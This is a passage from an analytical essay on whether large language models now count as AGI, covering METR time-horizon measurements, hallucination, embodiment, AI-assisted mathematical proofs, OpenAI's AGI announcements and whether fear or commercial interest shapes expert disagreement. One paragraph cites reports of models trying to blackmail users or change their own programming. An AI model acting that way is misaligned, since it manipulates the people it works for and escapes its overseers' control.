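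However, equal multiples may not represent equal progress. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the recent gains more impressive than the early ones.

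METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and colleagues (2026), updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

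Huxiu describes a similar weakness in a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately. The shop also lost $62,000 in its first four months, but this proves little because new shops often lose money. The models can now plan well when someone else has defined success, but they are worse at deciding what deserves attention.

### Reliability and hallucination

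METR's formula for the chance that a model completes a task is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, setting h to 12 hours and β to about 0.6 reproduces METR's two figures. The formula then gives a 95% chance of success on a five-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task, 66% on a four-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task.

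A person who could complete twelve-hour expert tasks half the time would rarely fail at five-minute ones. But METR warns that a few odd failures on easy tasks distort the curve, and that reasonable alternatives can double the 80% horizon. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest, so trying again would help only with the last group.

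Small error rates add up in ordinary work. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time has slightly less than an even chance of completing a job of 23 independent steps without a mistake, unless someone catches the errors along the way.

People also fail at trivial tasks. METR mentions research suggesting that they fail between one in 200 and one in 100. The commentary's standard doesn't require perfection, so by that standard occasional failures on easy tasks look more like a fault in an intelligent system than a lack of intelligence. Such failures may still stop an employer from leaving a model unsupervised.

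Chen and colleagues give a similar answer about hallucination. They say it is becoming less common, and that humans also confidently assert false memories. The AAAI chapter on factuality lends the comparison with humans some support. It describes LLMs as rebuilding memories from scattered pieces of information instead of retrieving them from a fixed store, which is also how psychologists usually describe human memory.

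Freschi objected that an LLM "just picks the wrong statistic correlate" and so makes mistakes quite unlike a person's. Another commenter, nikolasdi, made the more practical complaint that an LLM's errors are unpredictable, whereas a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, and her errors will probably cluster there. Nikolasdi's objection is better, because a strange error does little harm if the system warns people that it may be wrong.

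There are some signs of improvement. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked for a job-search website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked for more than 13 minutes without asking anything, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. Recognising that it lacked a crucial fact is part of what nikolasdi wanted, but OpenAI chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how often Astra does this.

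### Bodies and the physical world

The commentary answers the objection about bodies with the examples of Stephen Hawking and imaginary aliens. Will Conner thought this missed the real reason for the objection, which is that general intelligence may require "receiving and responding adaptively to feedback from one's environment". That doesn't require arms or legs. Astra receives feedback and adapts to it in every ARC-AGI-3 game, so Conner's version of the objection is now much weaker. The AAAI chapter also acknowledges that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning causal models.

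The same chapter gives a second reason to care about embodiment. Writers leave out mundane knowledge they assume everyone shares, so a system that learns from text will never encounter some of it. Among the survey respondents who answered questions about embodied AI, 75% considered embodiment important for the future of AI research, though only 20% thought such research had to involve robots.

Spatial reasoning may be one of the gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for it. Duffy suggested at Daily Nous that the gap might be as temporary as chatbots' earlier trouble with arithmetic, since developers were already building models that learn from more than text. Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle whether the gap has closed, because the games are two-dimensional and, according to OpenAI, the model receives each frame as text.

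For the commentary's purposes, robots and self-driving cars don't supply the abilities said to be missing. AGI Society mentions Waymo's comparisons of its cars' crash rates with human drivers', but those cars aren't LLMs, and their success doesn't add to what an LLM can do.

### Goals and a sense of self

Chen and colleagues accept that LLMs "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted". They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. They think such a system would be intelligent even though it never acted unprompted. Conner objected that general intelligence plausibly requires a system to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. The oracle example doesn't refute this, because a system that only answers questions might be intelligent without being generally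 intelligent.

Here too, the evidence supports the commentary better than its own argument did. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't tell players what to aim for, and Astra found the goals and changed its plans as it learned. The games' designers did put those goals there for players to find, as a critic can point out, but people also mostly work towards goals that come from their jobs or families. The failure of the AI-designed tests at METR is stronger evidence for Conner's view, because inventing a worthwhile test requires deciding for oneself what is worth finding out.

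Another commenter, Andrew, suggested that LLMs already had goals of their own, citing reports that some had tried to blackmail users or change their own programming. Someone posting as "Not so fast" answered that a chatbot that writes about being enslaved is producing the kind of text its role calls for. That is a convincing explanation of what a chatbot writes, but a program that really changes its own settings has changed them whatever role it was playing. Even that wouldn't show that it had a lasting goal.

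The same exchange bears on the objection that LLMs lack a sense of self. An LLM's statements about itself are weak evidence either way, because it learned to say "I" from people. But a competent agent does need to keep track of where it is, what it has tried and what it doesn't know. Astra's game notes recorded its position, what it was carrying and its unfinished plans. If a sense of self means more than this, such as a continuous life story or an inner experience, it is hard to see why an agent would need one to solve problems.

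### Does the new mathematics reach the superhuman level?

Chen and colleagues reserved their highest level of evidence for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs and didn't claim that the models of early 2026 had met it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. The hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as roughly 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

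A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the statement and the proof were correct. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since reduced the proof to about 76,000 lines. Alpöge did not release a conventional paper with the proof, and mathematicians are only beginning to write explanations that people can read.

In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that the algebraic complexity classes VP and VNP differ, settling a 1979 conjecture related to the P versus NP problem. Astra also did the detailed proof work that month on a long-standing problem about putting the Standard Model of particle physics on a discrete grid. The physicist Nathaniel Craig, who supplied a strategy for it, called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

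Craig shaped the approach, and Alpöge collaborated with Claude throughout. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians also confirmed that the formal statement matched the one their field had been trying to prove, which a proof checker can't determine. Anthropic left that judgement to AI readers for its VP and VNP proof. But expert guidance can't explain all the results, because a 16-year-old student produced some of November's solutions to combinatorial conjectures with an AI system she ran from her laptop.

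The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is superhuman if the word means doing what the best humans had failed to do. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years. Alpöge and a machine produced the proof together, but people working with one another had not managed it.

Whether a discovery is "revolutionary" is a separate question from whether it is difficult. The commentary ends by invoking Copernicus and Darwin, who changed how people understood the world. Most mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so a proof would change their understanding mainly through its ideas, which they are still extracting from the code. A new theory of gravity would be closer to what Copernicus did. The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed one in November after working with Astra, but other physicists dispute it. AI has therefore reached the superhuman level in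 mathematics if the measure is difficulty, but whether it has revolutionized science is still open.

### The announcements of September

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang made their claims before most of these results. Brockman told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." At a press briefing, he welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When one asked whether this was an official announcement, Brockman answered, according to Huxiu, that AGI had become more of a spiritual concept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said a week earlier that the company wasn't quite there, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was 80% of the way.

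AGI Society responded on 10 September by comparing Astra's results with the many tests researchers have proposed. It found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence and none on others, and it concluded that there is no generally accepted test. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. Some of the proposed tests need a body, such as the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee.

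AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the motion of fluids, came from an unreleased model stronger than Astra, and Astra only formalised and checked it. The comparison relies on earlier GPT models for the Turing test. The commentary's evidence also combined achievements from different systems, but this weakness matters less now that a single model has done well at unfamiliar games, advanced mathematics and practical computer work.

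People could know exactly what Astra can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, just as biologists know a great deal about viruses but disagree about whether they are alive. So it doesn't follow that so much disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived, which is the bolder conclusion Huxiu draws on the grounds that nobody would argue about the real thing.

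## Whether fear and money explain the disagreement

Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to definitions, but they also think fear makes people reluctant to accept AGI and commercial interests distort their judgement of it. Many doubters also blame money, but they think it makes AI look better than it is.

### Fear and human uniqueness

Mikhail Belkin told Johnson that the topic is emotionally charged "because it challenges human exceptionalism". He and his co-authors also describe a fear of social upheaval, and they borrow Turing's phrase "heads in the sand" for people who deny that machines can think because they dread the consequences. Turing suspected that intellectuals felt this dread most strongly, since they value thinking more than other people do. That makes the explanation plausible for AI researchers, but it isn't evidence that they feel this way.

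Some doubters seem to consider human intelligence special. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called it "so outstanding" that computers may never match it, and would need a long time if they did. But a researcher could easily reach the same view by watching computers fall short for decades.

A survey from the same winter as AAAI's is a better test. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in fields such as language processing, machine learning and neuroscience. Only 29% agreed that current LLM-based systems were intelligent. Respondents also marked which living things and machines on a list they considered intelligent. Almost everyone chose humans, and LLMs ranked between ants and amoebas.

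Belief in human uniqueness can't explain that ranking, because someone who thinks only humans are intelligent wouldn't choose ants. A bias towards living things might explain it, but respondents may also have judged that ants cope better with new surroundings, since 83% considered adaptability relevant to intelligence and 55% thought LLMs lacked it. Will Conner made a related point at Daily Nous, where he called it unfair to accuse people of anthropocentrism for saying that intelligence needs a body, since many of them consider some molluscs intelligent.

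People who fear what AI will do often believe it will be powerful. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, are also among the most prominent people warning about it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about AI that could take over AI research. Six of them raised the loss of jobs or human relevance, a concern about what happens if the technology works. One professor expected companies to need fewer researchers and said, "You become irrelevant."

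People sometimes deny what they fear, so these examples don't refute the emotional explanation. Neither study tested it, which would require measuring how threatened researchers feel and checking whether, among those who know the same models equally well, the most threatened are also the most likely to deny AGI.

### What a motive can show

A commenter at Daily Nous, posting as "Student Philosopher", thought that someone with a compelling argument wouldn't need to mention their opponents' biases. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. A hypochondriac's fear of illness doesn't show that he is well. Similarly, whether AI frightens Stuart Russell doesn't affect how good his argument about fixed circuits is.

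Chen and colleagues mostly avoid this mistake, because they answer ten objections on their merits and offer fear to explain why people resist the conclusion. The exception is their answer to the objection about bodies, where they rely partly on a charge of anthropocentric bias in place of an argument.

Motives matter more when people rely on researchers' opinions instead of their arguments, as anyone who quotes the 76% does. As an invented example, suppose an unbiased researcher had an 80% chance of calling scaling "unlikely" to succeed if it was going to fail, and a 20% chance if it was going to work. An answer of "unlikely" would then favour failure by four to one. If fear raised those chances to 90% and 60%, the same answer would favour failure by only 1.5 to one. The bias would make the opinion weaker evidence that scaling will fail, but wouldn't make it worthless.

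The same reasoning applies to companies that want to impress investors. Huxiu recalls that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems. The mathematician who maintains the list replied that the model had only found existing solutions, and the post was taken down. In August 2026 OpenAI again announced solutions to ten open problems, this time with proofs that a computer could check. The company had much the same motive both times, so nobody could have used the motive to tell which announcement to believe.

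### The charge of hype

Rodney Brooks chaired the AAAI report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which argues that hype has harmed the field before. It cites a historian's conclusion that AI funding collapsed in the late 1980s because a bubble burst. More recently, social scientists made plans for truck drivers expected to lose their jobs to self-driving trucks, which didn't arrive when predicted.

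About 170 of the 475 survey respondents chose to answer this chapter's questions. Of these, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, and 90% said the mismatch hinders research. The 90% combines 74% who thought hype was driving the direction of research, 12% who thought theoretical work was suffering and 4% who thought fewer students were interested in academic research.

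The wording of the questions weakens both results. Respondents who thought people underestimated AI would also have denied that perception matches reality, so the 79% may include some who hold the opposite of the chapter's view. There are probably few of them, since 78% wanted a community initiative to counter hype by checking claims about AI. The 90% comes from a question about "in what way" the mismatch was hindering research, which assumes that it was.

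Henry Kautz took the opposite view, telling Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems and that their perceptions are a year or two out of date. Brooks told the same site that much public discussion accepts the hype too readily. Both could be right, because Brooks was warning about predictions of what is coming "any second now", while Kautz was talking about existing systems.

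If Kautz's estimate still held in February 2026, many readers of the commentary were picturing models from between early 2024 and early 2025, before the olympiad medals. This would explain much of their surprise without appealing to fear or money. Busy people try a chatbot, form an impression and don't check again for a year. A researcher who had worked at a leading AI company gave a similar explanation in an interview with Field and colleagues, saying that people there remember what models could do two and four years earlier and which objections from that time turned out to be false.

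### AGI as a contract term

For almost seven years, money depended directly on the definition of AGI. Under a clause in its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause's wording from Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI in 2019. According to Huxiu, the clause was meant to protect OpenAI's mission, on the theory that AGI would be too important for one company to own.

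| Date | How the companies would recognise AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board would declare it | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
| 2023 | OpenAI's systems would be able to earn about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and independent experts would verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and its share of revenue |
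| April 2026 | No longer relevant | Nothing |

The profit test is the clearest case of the distortion that Chen and colleagues complain about. Under that test, a machine that could do everything a person can would not have counted as AGI if competition kept its price too low. The terms OpenAI (2025) later announced replaced this test with a judgement by experts, but also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. The final version, from OpenAI (2026), sets fixed dates and has OpenAI pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

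While the clause was in force, OpenAI could gain from a declaration of AGI and Microsoft could lose. Yet both chief executives played the idea down in 2025. Sam Altman said AGI was "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to award itself an AGI milestone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. Nadella's view suited Microsoft's interests. It is less obvious that Altman's view suited OpenAI's, though a declaration could have started an expensive dispute. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a contractual dispute as almost inevitable, given the secrecy of the agreement and the sums involved.

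The clause was still in force when Nature published the commentary but had been gone for four months when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that no contract depended on it any longer. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes these remarks from the technology site The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman left users to decide whether the model met the definition.

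Huxiu sensibly declines to infer that OpenAI dropped the clause so that it could use the word freely, because companies have many commercial reasons to change a contract, and Brockman may well believe what he said. The contract can't have been his motive, since a declaration would have brought a contractual benefit before April but not in September. But he was launching a product, and the remark was good advertising whether or not he believed it.

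### Interests on each side

Companies that build LLMs have the most obvious interest in saying that AGI is close. Kersting told Barfield that they have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thinks even their warnings of danger help those investments pay off, because if the technology is too dangerous for anyone else to operate, everyone depends on the companies that own it.

Academics can have the opposite incentive. A professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is "a cultural thing in academia", where someone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. A doctoral student said that academics who bring up runaway AI progress risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought such academics might even lose funding. Only 25 of the 182 people invited to be interviewed agreed, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts. The interviews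 also concerned the idea of AI rapidly improving itself, which is a stronger claim than the commentary's.

Research programmes are also at stake, because work on symbolic reasoning or world models looks less urgent if LLMs are enough for AGI. Yann LeCun's start-up will be worth more if he is right that LLMs can't reach AGI, although he already held this view while Meta was paying him. Of the respondents who answered AAAI's questions about hype, 87% wanted to teach the public, including journalists and venture capitalists, about the variety of AI techniques. This is a reasonable aim, but such teaching would also help researchers whose techniques have lost funding and students to LLMs.

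Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, also declared a commercial interest, a job at Goodfire AI, which studies how AI models work internally. He told Johnson that our lack of understanding of LLMs "grows more important as the systems grow more capable", which is also a good reason to pay for Goodfire's kind of research. But Goodfire's business depends on LLMs being powerful and poorly understood, whether or not anyone calls them AGI. The other three authors work at a university, like most of the survey's respondents.

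Commercial interest doesn't always encourage talk of AGI. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies mostly want to make money from applications, and that people there think explosive AI progress is years away. Talk of AGI is probably most profitable where investors are funding a distant goal.

### Views by employer, field and seniority

If salaries shaped researchers' judgements, researchers in industry and academia should give clearly different forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found only small differences among the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts on its panel. But Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the panel as a whole expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies claim. The larger gap seems to be between executives and everyone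 else, which makes sense if the people who raise money are the most likely to exaggerate.

A clear difference in views between employees of different organisations wouldn't prove that money had changed anyone's mind. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, pointed out to Barfield that people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals about when they wanted AGI built, and found little agreement even within each group. But wanting AGI soon is different from expecting it, and fewer than 20 of the respondents worked in industry.

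The answers that Højer and colleagues collected differ much more by seniority and field:

| Group | Agreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent |
|---|---|
| Students | 56% |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 48% |
| Senior researchers | 23% |
| Cognitive science | 45% |
| AI | 27% |
| Computational linguistics | 14% |

These groups mostly agreed about what intelligence requires, so different definitions don't explain the gaps. Self-interest might, since LLMs displaced many of the methods that computational linguists had spent their careers developing, and senior researchers had more to lose than students. But computational linguists also know a lot about how language models fail, and senior researchers have lived through more bubbles. Students may also have spent more time with the newest models, which would fit Kautz's explanation.

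Respondents who wanted to create intelligent technology, about 16% of the total, were more likely to say that LLMs were already intelligent. The association was modest, at 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The goal could have influenced the belief or the belief the goal, because people are more likely to pursue a goal they think is within reach.
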